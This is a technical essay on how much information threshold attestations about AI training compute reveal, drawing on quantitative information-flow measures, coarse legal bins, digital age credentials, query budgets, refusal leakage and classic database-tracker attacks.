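If a regulator thinks a developer is 95% likely to be below the threshold, a "yes, below" answer gives 0.07 bits of information and a "no" gives 4.3 bits. Routine confirmations from a developer expected to comply therefore reveal almost nothing.

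The 4.3 bits can exceed the 1-bit min-capacity of a yes/no question because min-capacity limits the average leakage, not the leakage from each answer. A developer that has capped its leakage at 1 bit can still reveal 10 bits if the verifier happens to ask about the single part that contains the secret.

Repeating an identical proof about an unchanged secret reveals nothing new. After the first "below 10^26" proof for a finished training run, the verifier is certain of the answer, so p is 1 and a repeat carries log2(1) = 0 bits. Repeated proofs about a running total can still reveal information, because the total can cross the threshold between reports.

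The obvious way to calculate leakage for the answer actually given is to subtract the uncertainty after the answer from the uncertainty before it, but this sometimes gives a negative result. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, review an example by Nataliia Bielova. A secret is 00, 10 or 11, with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and a program reveals whether it is 00. If it isn't, the attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits of entropy to 1, so the calculated leakage is −0.33 bits, even though the attacker has learned that the first digit is 1.

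This could easily happen with compute. Suppose a rival trusts an old estimate and spreads a 95% chance evenly over eight neighbouring parts of the range just below a threshold, and the remaining 5% evenly over the 512 parts above it. If the developer proves that the count is at or above the threshold, the rival's entropy rises from 3.6 bits to 9 bits, and its chance of naming the right part falls from 12% to 0.2%. Subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of −5.4 bits, as if the proof had made the secret safer, when in fact the rival has learned that its estimate was wrong.

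Soares and colleagues trace the error to using the old belief for two purposes, choosing the attacker's action and judging how well that action would do. After the answer, only the new belief is a sensible standard for judging. Their measure therefore compares two attackers who share the same goal:

- Bob acts on the belief from before the answer.
- Alice acts on the belief from after it.

Alice's belief determines both expected gains, and the leakage is hers minus his. It is never negative. With Shannon's scoring rule, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The leakage is 3 bits in Bielova's example. For an honest threshold proof it is log2(1/p), so the rival with the bad estimate has learned 4.3 bits. Averaged over all possible answers, the new measure agrees with the established ones.

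Soares and colleagues also show that an extra layer of protection can help an attacker in a single case. In their example, a health company answers whether its database contains a case of some disease, using a program that gives the true answer two times in three. The true answer is "no", but the program happens to say "yes", so an attacker guesses "yes" with 67% confidence and is wrong. The engineers decide that 67% is too high and add a second step that leaves "no" alone and turns half of the "yes" answers into "no". If the step changes this answer to "no", the attacker is only 56% confident but guesses right. The engineers, who know the true answer, can see that the step hurt in this case, although on average it cuts the attacker's chance of success from 67% to 58%.

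The measure is limited because someone has to decide whose belief is better informed. This is easy for a series of honest answers about one fixed secret, because the verifier with more of the answers knows more. But when two rivals have different private estimates, neither belief is an obvious standard for judging the other.

### What the bits leave out

None of these formulas supplies the prior. For example, a verifier might know only that a count lies between 10^24 and 10^28. If it spreads its belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, asking whether the count is above 10^26 leaks 1 bit on Shannon's measure. If it spreads its belief evenly on an ordinary scale, it is already 99% sure that the count is above 10^26, and the same question leaks 0.08 bits.

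The verifier's belief may also be mistaken. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone propose a version of min-entropy leakage that accounts for this, because the information attackers gather from social networks and forums can be inaccurate, misleading or outdated. Estimates of secret training compute, which are often based on press reports, could have the same faults.

Min-capacity doesn't require a prior, but it can be much higher than the actual leakage. It assigns 1 bit to a question about the 10^26 threshold even if every verifier already knows the answer. A developer that uses min-capacity as its limit will sometimes refuse questions whose answers would have revealed nothing.

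The number of bits leaked is also a poor measure of how much an answer matters. Alvim and colleagues describe a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, that reveals the password of one user chosen at random. The leakage is 10 bits whether an attacker wants every password or any one of them. But the chance of guessing the whole list rises from 2^-10,000 to 2^-9,990, which is still negligible, while the chance of guessing any one password rises from one in 1,024 to certainty.

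For such cases, Braun and colleagues introduced additive leakage, which subtracts the earlier chance of a correct guess from the later one instead of dividing by it. With 1,024 equally likely parts, one halving question raises that chance by only 0.1 percentage points. One yes/no question can raise it by at most 50 points, which happens when the verifier has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely values on opposite sides of the threshold. A prior that treats every value as equally likely is therefore not always the worst case for additive leakage.

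Alvim and colleagues suggest using a gain function that gives the economic value of the attacker's knowledge, so that additive leakage is the monetary value of the attack, which the attacker can compare with its cost. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to expand its cluster. Expanding earns $200 million if a developer's compute is at or above 10^26 FLOP and loses $150 million if it is below, and the rival thinks both equally likely. Without further information, the rival expands and expects to earn $25 million. With a threshold attestation, it expands only if the developer's compute is at or above the threshold, and expects to earn $100 million. The attestation's single bit is therefore worth $75 million. It also quadruples the rival's expected gain, whereas one bit could at most double it if losses were impossible.

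If a rival would profit from expanding whether or not the threshold is met, it would expand either way, and the one-bit answer would be worth nothing to it. The value of a threshold attestation therefore depends on whether the answer at that particular threshold could change a decision, and a rival has good reason to keep that secret.

A rival's gain from an answer may also differ from the developer's loss. An answer of "at or above" could greatly harm a developer by bringing it under a new legal duty, even if no rival can use the information. If an answer helps a rival plan its next cluster, the developer may not be harmed until much later, when the rival's model comes out.

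## Fixed thresholds and coarse bins

A developer can limit how many different patterns of answers a verifier could see, even though it cannot control what its rivals already believe or which decisions its answers will affect. The simplest way is for the developer and its regulators to use fixed thresholds, which they choose before anyone gives an answer and don't change in response to answers. Fixed thresholds divide the possible values of the secret into bins, and all the values in a bin produce the same answers to every permitted question.

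### Counting the bins

The answers to k fixed thresholds place an unchanging secret x in one of k + 1 bins, because if x is below one threshold, it is also below every higher one. Repeating or reordering the questions doesn't create more bins. The min-capacity is therefore log2(k + 1) bits, compared with k bits for k adaptive questions.

The table applies both rules to a count between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP. "Width" is the ratio of the top to the bottom of the verifier's final range, if the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

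| Questions (k) | Bins with fixed thresholds | Limit (bits) | Width | Parts with adaptive questions | Limit (bits) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 | 128 | 7 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.009 |

Each extra bit of information about x requires about twice as many fixed thresholds but only one more adaptive question. If x is a running total, the date it crosses a threshold also reveals information, and coarse bins don't limit how much.

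### What the permitted questions can tell apart

Boreale and Pampaloni prove a more general version of this limit, which covers any kind of question, including those whose answers contain random errors. They call two secrets indistinguishable if every permitted question gives each possible answer with the same probability for both. Indistinguishable secrets form classes, which are the bins when the questions are about thresholds. No series of questions, however long or well chosen, can reveal more on average than telling the adversary which class holds the secret, because each answer has the same probability for every secret in that class.

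The result holds for every continuous and concave measure of uncertainty. A measure is concave if choosing at random between two ways of producing a secret leaves the adversary at least as uncertain as the two ways do on average. Examples are Shannon entropy, the chance of a wrong guess and, for numerical secrets, the variance.

If answers are always correct, the adversary reaches the limit by asking every permitted question once. If answers contain independent random errors, the adversary can still get as close to the limit as it likes by repeating every question, but this takes longer.

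With K bins, an adversary can learn at most log2(K) bits of Shannon leakage, and its chance of guessing correctly can rise by at most 1 − 1/K. Four bins therefore allow at most 2 bits of leakage and a rise of at most 75 percentage points.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker has a table of ten hospital records without names and knows that one of them belongs to John Doe. The attacker can ask a truthful source for Doe's postcode, age and discharge date. Two pairs of records match on all three, so the answers divide the table into eight classes. An attacker who asks all three questions picks the right record eight times in ten on average. If Doe's record is in one of the matching pairs, the attacker can never tell whether he had heart disease or flu. If it is in the other, the attacker can never tell whether he had obesity or heart disease. Grouping values into bins deliberately creates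 such matches.

Adaptive questions, each chosen after seeing the earlier answers, hardly help when a law has only three thresholds, but they can help a lot when many questions are permitted. Boreale and Pampaloni describe a set of numbered envelopes in which one contains a secret and each of the others contains the number of that envelope. An adversary who reads each envelope before choosing the next needs to open at most two, while one who must choose them all in advance may have to open nearly all of them.

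The paper proves that if a compact logical formula describes the system, deciding whether any single question leaks more than a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a regulator with a list of compute thresholds only has to mark them on a line and count the gaps.

### How wide a bin should be

Bins for compute should cover equal ratios instead of equal differences. Four equal-width bins from 10^24 to 10^28 have boundaries at about 2.5, 5 and 7.5 × 10^27. The top bin then reveals a count to within a factor of 1.33, while the bottom bin covers a factor of 2,500. With boundaries at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, every bin covers a factor of ten, so a large developer gets the same protection as a small one.

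The right width depends on how precise an estimate a rival needs. Suppose a rival needs to know the count to within a factor of r, and considers all values in a bin equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Its best guess is near the middle of the bin. That guess always succeeds if the bin's width is r² or less, and otherwise succeeds with probability 2 × log(r) / log(width).

| Width of the bin | Chance of a guess within a factor of 1.1 | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 2 |
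|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 17% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 8% | 35% | 60% |
| 100 | 4% | 18% | 30% |

A tenfold bin protects well against a rival trying to calculate a developer's utilisation to within 10%, but much less well against one that only wants to know roughly how large a cluster to build.

Outside information, such as a public estimate of the count, can make a bin hide less than its width suggests, and so can the developer's incentives. If passing 10^26 brings expensive legal duties, a developer may plan a run to stop just short of it. A rival that suspects this will guess 9.9 × 10^25 instead of the middle of the bin, and will often be right.

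The number of bins limits how much an answer reveals on average, but an answer that falls in a rarely occupied bin can reveal far more. If only one or two developers in the world could have trained a model above 10^28 FLOP, placing a model in a bin that starts there would nearly identify its developer. The regulator can merge that bin with the one below, but then cannot apply different rules to the two groups.

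The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members issue driving licences, uses bins for body weight on digital licences. Its *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines* define ten ranges, such as 60 to 70 kg and 71 to 86 kg, so a weight range reveals at most 3.3 bits on average. Most of the ranges are 30 pounds wide. Equal-width bins do little harm here because most adults' weights are within a factor of two or three of each other, not ten thousand. But few drivers fall in the two end bins, up to 31 kg and 146 kg or more, so those ranges come closer to identifying a person.

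### Overlapping rules

Regulators may each choose sensible bins that together give the developer poor protection. Suppose one has thresholds at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27, and another has thresholds at 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Both use tenfold bins, but anyone who sees both sets of answers has bins only about threefold wide. If a third regulator sets a threshold at 1.2 × 10^26, a model between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26 is in a bin only 20% wide, and a guess at the midpoint is off by at most 10%.

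Two rules with k1 and k2 thresholds together produce up to k1 + k2 + 1 bins. If they use the same thresholds, the second rule adds no bins.

Two rules with the same threshold can together reveal a narrower range than either would alone if they count compute differently. Suppose both have a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but only one counts the compute that the developer used for fine-tuning after the main run. A model could be above the limit under that rule and below it under the other. If a rival believes that fine-tuning adds at most 10%, it can infer that the main run took between 0.91 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

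At the end of 2026, the main legal thresholds happen to overlap well. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, images or video. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26, and so does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that sells its models in all three places has one of four combinations of legal status:

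| Training compute (FLOP) | Status that the compute thresholds imply | Width of the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 | No duties under these thresholds | No lower limit |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | General-purpose model in the EU | 100 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | Also presumed systemic risk in the EU | 10 |
| Above 10^26 | Also a frontier model in California and New York | No upper limit |

The combined status therefore reveals at most 2 bits about compute. A rival that considers all values between 10^24 and 10^28 equally likely on a logarithmic scale learns 1.5 bits on average. New York's threshold adds nothing because it is the same as California's. If a developer's models are all well above 10^26, their status reveals nothing about their relative sizes.

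A model's legal status is also weaker evidence of its compute than a threshold attestation. The Act's compute rule is a presumption, and compute is only one of the guidelines' criteria for a general-purpose model, so an outsider cannot always infer a model's compute from its status.

Scher and Thiergart plan verification for a treaty that would keep total training compute below "some agreed-upon threshold", but they leave the number open. A limit of 10^26 would create no new bin because that threshold is already in law. A limit of 3 × 10^26 would create a fifth bin, only a factor of three wide, and raise the maximum information revealed to 2.3 bits. A developer's first model above 10^26 might well fall in that bin. To protect secrecy, treaty negotiators should reuse a threshold already in law unless they have a strong reason not to.

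### Age credentials

Designers of digital age checks have already faced these problems. Someone's date of birth is a secret number, and a statement such as "over 18" is a threshold attestation about their age.

The most complete rules are for driving licences on phones. The 2020 draft of the international standard for them, ISO/IEC 18013-5, defines statements named age_over_NN, where NN is any number from 00 to 99. Under the draft, the phone looks for the nearest statement on the licence at or above the requested age and returns it if it is true. It returns a "false" only for the exact age requested. The published standard, ISO (2021), has a clause with the same heading as the draft's, "nearest 'true' attestation above request".

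The licence holds only the statements its issuer put there. AAMVA tells issuers to include a statement for each age question that is common in their area, and its example has 18, 21 and 65. A shop could ask about any of a hundred ages, but with these three statements the reply depends only on whether the customer is under 18, 18 to 20, 21 to 64, or 65 and over. If the shop asks a 40-year-old for age_over_19, the phone answers that age_over_21 is true. If it asks a 20-year-old, the phone returns no statement. A shop that knows the issuer's list can infer that this customer is under 21, unless the customer refused to answer. All hundred requests together reveal at most 2 bits about the customer's age.

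Coarse bins prevent honest people from proving some true claims. The 20-year-old is over 19 but can't prove it with these statements. Similarly, a developer with a count of 5 × 10^25 could not use thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 to prove that its count was below 6 × 10^25.

Bins protect a secret only if no permitted question is finer than the bins. The AAMVA guidelines also require licences to contain the holder's exact age in years, and they forbid the app to require a reader to identify itself before releasing any of the standard items. A shop may therefore ask for the exact age, and the holder's only protection is to refuse. In Boreale and Pampaloni's theorem, that one question creates as many classes as there are ages, so the list of coarse questions no longer matters.

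Under the EU's *Age Verification Profile*, the app stores only one kind of statement, that the user is older than 18, and no data from identity documents. Websites therefore can't ask finer questions about age, and the answer puts users into one of two bins, revealing at most 1 bit. The profile recommends but doesn't require a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed the statement, that the statement is true, that the app can sign a fresh challenge from the website, and that the credential has not expired. Without such a proof, the website may see more than the answer, such as the time of signing, which the profile's example credential gives to the second.

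Denmark's digital wallet uses more thresholds. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Implementing age verification with Danish digital identity wallet* lists statements for ages 13, 15, 16 and 18, and a website can ask for one or several at once. These four thresholds make five bins, so they reveal at most 2.3 bits. But the bin between 15 and 16 is only one year wide, so a website that asks for all four statements learns the exact age in years of a 15-year-old, the agency's own example, although the app never states it. A website that needs only "over 16" can ask for that alone. The wallet also uses each credential only once, so that two websites can't compare credentials to recognise the same person.

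Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app*, a 2025 talk for app makers, describes a system in which an app can name up to three ages in a request, creating up to four ranges. Each range must cover at least two years, and a request for a narrower one returns an error. For example, an app that asks about 13 and 16 learns that a 14-year-old user is 13 to 15.

### How daily checks expose a birthday

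Coarse bins are not enough to hide a person's age, because it keeps rising. Suppose a website knows that a user is 17 and checks every day whether they have turned 18. The answer changes on their birthday, which gives the website their full date of birth. Since there were 365 possible dates, the repeated yes-or-no question has revealed about 8.5 bits. Monthly checks would have revealed about 3.6 bits.

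Websites can't safely solve this by checking each user's age only once, even though a user who is old enough stays old enough. Bellovin (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, explains that an adult could set up an account with their own credential and then give or sell the password to a child, so websites have a legitimate reason to keep checking. He also recommends that credentials expire fairly quickly.

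The driving-licence draft reduces the problem by calculating the answers as of the date the credential becomes valid. A credential that became valid the day before someone's 21st birthday keeps showing them as under 21 until they get a new one. The change in the answer then reveals when they renewed the credential, which may be weeks after the birthday. The EU profile's example credential lasts 90 days. If a website saw only credentials issued on a fixed 90-day cycle, it could date a birthday to within about three months. A user who gets a new credential on their birthday loses this protection.

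Apple goes further and, by default, gives an app new information about a user's age only on the anniversary of the first answer. If a child first answered in March and turns 13 in June, the app continues to see "12 or under" until the following March. A single app therefore can't learn when in the year the birthday falls. On the nth anniversary, the child is exactly n years older than on the day of the first answer, so asking whether they are at least 13 is the same as asking whether they were at least 13 − n on that first day. All the answers, over any number of years, depend only on the child's age in whole years on the first day.

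There are two ways around this. Apps that received their first answers on different dates could pool their answers. If one app receives an age of 12 in March and another receives 13 for the same child in July, the birthday lies between those dates. Users can also make the app ask again at any time. Apple's example is a child who wants access to new features on the weekend after a birthday, and that request reveals the birthday to within a few days.

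Developers can't copy the anniversary rule directly. It works because everyone ages at the same known rate, but how fast a developer's compute grows is secret. A finished training run doesn't need such a rule, because its compute total never changes.

### When thresholds have to change

The main objection to fixed thresholds is that compute limits go out of date. Scher and Thiergart describe the size of a training run as "sometimes a proxy for risk", and they list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties of verification. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A limit that stayed at 10^26 would then allow far more capable models than intended. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds as technology develops.

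Each revision of a threshold is a new question, and it is an adaptive one if earlier answers prompted the revision. Suppose a finished model took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and remains on sale, and a regulator applies its current threshold to every model on the market each year. In the first year, the threshold is 10^26, and this model and many others are above it. The regulator finds that it is supervising too many models and raises the threshold to 10^27 in the second year. It is then supervising too few, so it lowers the threshold to 3 × 10^26 in the third year and 2 × 10^26 in the fourth. Anyone who has followed the model's status now knows that it took between 2 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, although the regulator was only trying to manage its workload.

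One response is for the regulator to publish a schedule of thresholds in advance. Five scheduled thresholds reveal at most 2.6 bits about a finished model, compared with up to 5 bits if the regulator chooses each threshold based on earlier answers.

The schedule can still create narrow bins. If the threshold halves every year, each bin is only a factor of two wide, and a rival who guesses its geometric midpoint is always within 41% of the true value. The regulator can avoid this by testing each model only against the threshold in force when its training finished. Each model then produces one yes/no result, which reveals at most 1 bit.

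This approach also suits the purpose of a falling threshold, which is lowered because new methods get more capability out of the same compute. A model trained with older methods doesn't become more capable when better ones are invented, so there is little reason to bring it under the new limit. But if a developer uses the new methods to train an old model further, the regulator could treat the result as a new model with a new count.

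However, developers may rush to finish training before the threshold falls. If a lower threshold starts in January and a rival sees a developer hurrying to finish a run in December, the rival can guess that the run's compute count lies between the old and new thresholds.

A larger problem is that the schedule commits the regulator to a forecast of efficiency gains. If the schedule assumes a threefold gain per year and the actual gain in one year is tenfold, the next threshold will be more than three times too high. Powerful models could then escape supervision until the regulator can change the schedule. If the threshold falls too fast, it burdens developers whose models pose little risk.

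Regulators could instead fix a grid of permitted thresholds and move freely between them. For example, a law could allow compute limits at any power of ten from 10^23 to 10^28, which gives six possible thresholds and seven bins. By Boreale and Pampaloni's theorem, the answers about a finished model can then never reveal more than 2.8 bits, even if the regulator changes the limit every month based on the previous answers. The legal thresholds at the end of 2026 are all already on this grid.

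A grid doesn't require a forecast, but it makes policy coarse. A regulator that thinks the right limit is 3 × 10^25 must choose between 10^25, which covers models it would rather leave alone, and 10^26, which misses some it wants to cover. It could add other tests, such as a capability evaluation, to separate the models within a bin, but those tests would reveal additional information.

Neither a schedule nor a grid works well in an emergency, such as a discovery that suddenly makes small training runs dangerous. A law could let the regulator set an unscheduled threshold then. Because min-capacities add, each such threshold leaks at most one more bit about each model it covers. The leak is usually smaller if the regulator sets the same threshold for everyone and bases it on public evidence, such as published research on training efficiency, because the threshold then doesn't depend on any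 one developer's earlier answers. This helps less when only a few developers are near the limit, because a regulator that knows all their answers would find it hard to ignore them when choosing the threshold.

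## Limits on the number of questions

A grid of permitted thresholds helps only if someone has set one up. A treaty may leave its threshold open, a regulator may need an exception, and a rival government may ask without any prior agreement. In these cases the developer can set a query budget, which limits how many questions it answers about one secret. *Secure Databases*, by Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, warned of the underlying risk in the 1970s, when it said that users might compromise a database by asking a series of questions and drawing inferences from the answers.

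### Three questions but not four

The binary-search formula, log2(W/w), also gives the number of questions a developer can answer while keeping a range of width W at least w wide, if the result is rounded down instead of up. For a range of 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP, W is 4 on a log10 scale. To keep the FLOP count uncertain by at least a factor of two, w is log10(2), or 0.301. The formula gives log2(13.3), or 3.7, so the developer can answer three questions that each halve the range. After three questions, the ends of the range differ by a factor of 3.2, and a fourth would reduce that to 1.8.

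| Uncertainty the developer wants to keep | Halving questions it can answer | Range they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Factor of 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Factor of 1.1 | 6 | 1.15 |

The question budget is smaller if the verifier already has a rough estimate. If a reliable public estimate is correct to within a factor of three in either direction, the starting range covers a factor of nine, and the developer can answer one halving question.

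### Two questions around a lucky guess

The table assumes that the verifier halves the range each time, but a verifier that already has an estimate can ask about thresholds near it. Suppose a rival has heard a rumour that the count is 3 × 10^26. It asks whether x is at or above 2.9 × 10^26, then whether it is at or above 3.1 × 10^26. If the answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, the rival knows x to within 7% after two questions, whereas repeatedly halving the full range would have taken eight.

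A rival with no information would succeed this way only 0.7% of the time, but one that thinks the rumour is as likely true as false would succeed about half the time. Limiting the number of questions guarantees only that some values of x stay hidden. Three yes/no answers split the range into at most eight parts. At least one part must span a factor of 3.2 or more, but the verifier can make the others as narrow as it likes.

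A budget therefore also needs a minimum bin width. If the developer accepts only thresholds at least a factor of two apart, at most twelve fit between 10^24 and 10^28, and no number of questions can narrow x to a range smaller than a factor of two.

With this rule in place, the number of questions matters less. Twelve evenly spaced thresholds make 13 bins, and three well-chosen questions narrow x to one or two of them, so the spacing of the thresholds provides most of the protection for a finished training run. The number of questions matters again when the verifier can ask about many related secrets, such as successive models or scores on several tests.

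### When a refusal is an answer

Instead of using the grid, a developer could try to judge each question as it comes and refuse the ones that would reveal too much, but this is harder than it looks.

Suppose the secret is 3, out of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the developer refuses to answer whenever the true answer would leave the verifier with fewer than 10 candidates. The verifier asks, "Is it below 5?" Answering "yes" would leave four candidates, so the developer refuses. If the secret were 5 or more, the developer would have answered "no", which leaves 96 candidates. A verifier who knows the rule therefore learns from the refusal that the secret is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

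The verifier can learn even more. The developer believes it has revealed nothing, so it still counts 100 candidates. When asked "Is it below 3?", it answers "no" because that seems to leave 98. When asked "Is it below 4?", it refuses again. The verifier now knows that the secret is 3, although the developer gave only one answer.

The sound rule is to refuse a question if either answer would leave too few candidates, here fewer than ten. The developer refuses "Is it below 5?" whatever the secret is, so the refusal reveals nothing. It answers "Is it below 50?", "Is it below 25?" and "Is it below 12?", and if all three answers are yes, the numbers from 1 to 11 remain. No threshold splits eleven candidates into two groups of at least ten, so the developer refuses every new question after that.

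For compute, the equivalent rule is to answer only if the threshold is at least twice the bottom of the remaining range and at most half the top. After three halvings, the range in the earlier example is 1.00 × 10^26 to 3.16 × 10^26. A fourth threshold would have to be at least 2.00 × 10^26 and at most 1.58 × 10^26, which is impossible. A verifier that starts near the bottom and doubles the threshold each time could ask up to twelve questions, but it could still never narrow x to a range whose top is less than twice its bottom.

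Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* include two examples, by the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, in which refusals reveal data. In one, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15, then asks for the largest and is refused. The largest number would reveal the other two only if all three were 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that they are. A developer could make the same mistake by stating the total compute of three training runs and then declining to state the largest.

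In the other example, each secret lies between 0 and 100, and the system must not reveal any of them to within 1. The system refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both must be close to 0 or both close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50, so the second can't be close to 100. The first two are therefore at most 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

### Simulatable auditing

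*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014) gives the general remedy, called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to answer using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given. Anyone who has seen the same history could work out the decision, so they provably learn nothing new from a refusal. The rule that considers both answers has this property.

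They also show why a tool for checking past answers cannot simply be reused to screen new questions. Such a tool looks for breaches in a list of true answers and cannot account for what a refusal reveals.

The other guarantees of simulatable auditing depend on how the designer defines a breach. For questions about the largest value in a group, Kenthapadi and colleagues protect against a user learning a value exactly. For sums, they use a stricter definition, which counts it as a breach if the answers greatly change the probability that a value lies in some small interval. A developer would want the stricter definition, because a rival that knows a compute count to within 1% gains little from learning the exact count.

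The drawback is that the developer refuses harmless questions. If the secret were 60, answering "no" to "Is it below 5?" would leave 96 candidates, but the sound rule still forbids that answer. A looser rule can also be safe. The developer could refuse "Is it below 5?" for secrets from 1 to 10 and answer it for the rest. A refusal would then leave ten candidates and a "no" would leave 90, so both meet the limit. The refusal reveals some information, but the developer sets the amount in advance.

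### Tracking what the verifier believes

Counting candidates treats them as equally likely. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) instead describes software that represents the verifier's beliefs about the secret as a probability distribution. The software updates the distribution after every answer and refuses any question that could raise the verifier's knowledge above a set limit.

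The limit can be numerical. The slides *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* give the example of a rule that nobody may know the exact amount of a bank transaction with more than 0.01% certainty. That implies at least 10,000 possible amounts, or a range of at least $100 if amounts are counted in cents. The possible values need not be consecutive, so a developer could also count uncertainty about which of two separate ranges contains the true value.

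Suppose a developer's policy is that no verifier may become more than 60% sure that x lies in any particular factor-of-two range. One verifier has heard the rumour of 3 × 10^26, gives it a 50% chance, and spreads the rest of its belief evenly over 10^24 to 10^28 on a logarithmic scale. It is already about 54% sure that x lies in a factor-of-two range around the rumoured figure. Learning that x is at least 10^26 would raise this to 72%, so the developer must refuse to answer whether x is at least 10^26. If the verifier had not heard the rumour, either answer would leave it at most 15% sure of any such range, and the developer could answer.

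Belief tracking catches the lucky guess that a simple count of questions misses. However, its guarantee depends on the assumed starting belief, and a developer rarely knows what a rival has heard. If the developer takes a rumour into account only when it knows the rumour is true, refusing a question confirms the rumour, so it has to include every public rumour and estimate, even the false ones. The policy may also forbid an answer that the law requires, so belief tracking suits voluntary claims better than legally required ones.

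Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Exact updating can be slow, so Mardziel and colleagues use an approximation that processes whole regions of values at once and is designed not to underestimate what the verifier knows. In their experiments, it handled several useful questions efficiently. Limiting the regions to simple shapes such as intervals, which are enough for a single compute count, made it much faster with little or no loss of precision.

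### Silence from a developer that can prove only true statements

Refusals also reveal information when the answers are zero-knowledge proofs, because a developer above the threshold can't prove that it is below. If developers below the threshold readily send the proof, silence suggests that a developer is above it, just as refusing to answer "Is it below 5?" suggests that the number is at least 5.

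Suppose a verifier thinks a developer is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and that 20% of developers below it stay silent for unrelated reasons such as cost. Silence then raises the chance that x is at or above the threshold from 50% to 83%.

The same inference applies to developers who volunteer claims. If a developer proves that its model took less than 10^26 FLOP, many outsiders will conclude that it couldn't prove "less than 10^25". Choosing the strongest true statement from a public list reveals which bin x is in, just as answering every question on the list would.

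The developer can avoid this by choosing, without regard to x, which thresholds it will answer questions about, and then proving whichever statement is true. Ideally, it publishes the list before training starts or adopts one that somebody else wrote. Silence about any other threshold then reveals nothing. A treaty can support this policy by penalizing refusals to answer questions on the list. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a procedural violation. That penalty should not apply to other questions.

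### Whose budget it is

A limit on questions has to cover all questions about a secret, whoever asks them, because verifiers can pool their answers. Six governments with three questions each would have eighteen in total, enough to find the count to four significant figures.

However, one verifier can waste a shared budget. A government friendly to the developer could use up all three questions by asking whether x is at or above 2, 4 and 8 × 10^24, even if everyone already expected the answers. The verifiers therefore have to agree on the questions. They also need a common record of what they have asked, or nobody can tell when the budget has run out.

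Repeated questions should not count toward the limit. The developer can store each reply and send it to anyone who asks the same question. It can also exempt questions whose answers follow from earlier ones, as "below 10^27" follows from "below 10^26". Stored replies about a running total need a date, because the total may have crossed the threshold since. Storing replies matters even more when answers contain random errors, because otherwise someone could repeat a question and average out the errors.

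The right rule is less clear when a developer releases a new model. If the question count resets, the verifier gets three more questions, and the answers can also reveal more about the old model. Suppose the first three answers placed the old model's compute between 1.00 × 10^26 and 3.16 × 10^26, and the verifier knows from the size of the cluster and the length of the run that the new model took 2.0 to 2.5 times as much. The new model's compute must then be between 2.0 × 10^26 and 7.9 × 10^26. Three more questions can narrow that range to a factor of 1.19. The verifier can then divide by the ratio to find the old model's compute to within a factor of 1.5, although the developer had promised to keep it uncertain by at least a factor of two.

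If the verifier knows the ratio of the new model's count to the old one's only to within a factor of four, answers about the new model usually reveal little about the old one. The developer can therefore reset the question budget when outsiders can't easily relate the new model to the last one. A fine-tuned version's count may differ from the original's by only a few per cent, so a new budget would in effect double the old one. A developer that often releases such versions would do better to keep one budget for the whole family, although regulators would then run out of questions just as the family grows more capable.

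### The tracker

Limits applied to each question separately have a long record of failure. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) studied databases that release statistics about a group of people unless the group is very small or includes nearly everyone. Without the second restriction, someone could subtract the group's total from the overall total and learn about the few people left out.

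In one example, a college database of twelve employees answers only questions about groups of two to ten. A user wants to know Professor Dodd's salary, and knows that she is the only woman among the computer science professors. The user can't ask about Dodd alone, but can ask for the total salary of all women ($90,000) and of all women who aren't computer science professors ($75,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

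This "individual tracker" depends on knowing something about Dodd, and the user needs a new one for each person. Denning and colleagues found that a single "general tracker" works for everybody in the database. In the example, "men" is one, because it covers seven people:

1. The user asks for the total salary of everyone who is either a man or a female computer science professor, and gets $119,000.
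2. The user asks the same about everyone who is either a woman or a female computer science professor, and gets $90,000.
3. These two totals count Dodd twice and everybody else once. The user subtracts the totals for men ($104,000) and women ($90,000), which count everyone once, and is left with $15,000.

If the smallest permitted group is k people, any group with at least 2k members and at least 2k non-members is a general tracker. Denning and colleagues prove that one exists if the database has at least 4k records in at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. Finding one is easy, since under simple assumptions more than 99% of the possible groups often qualify. When stricter limits rule out general trackers, a pair of groups can sometimes be used instead. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

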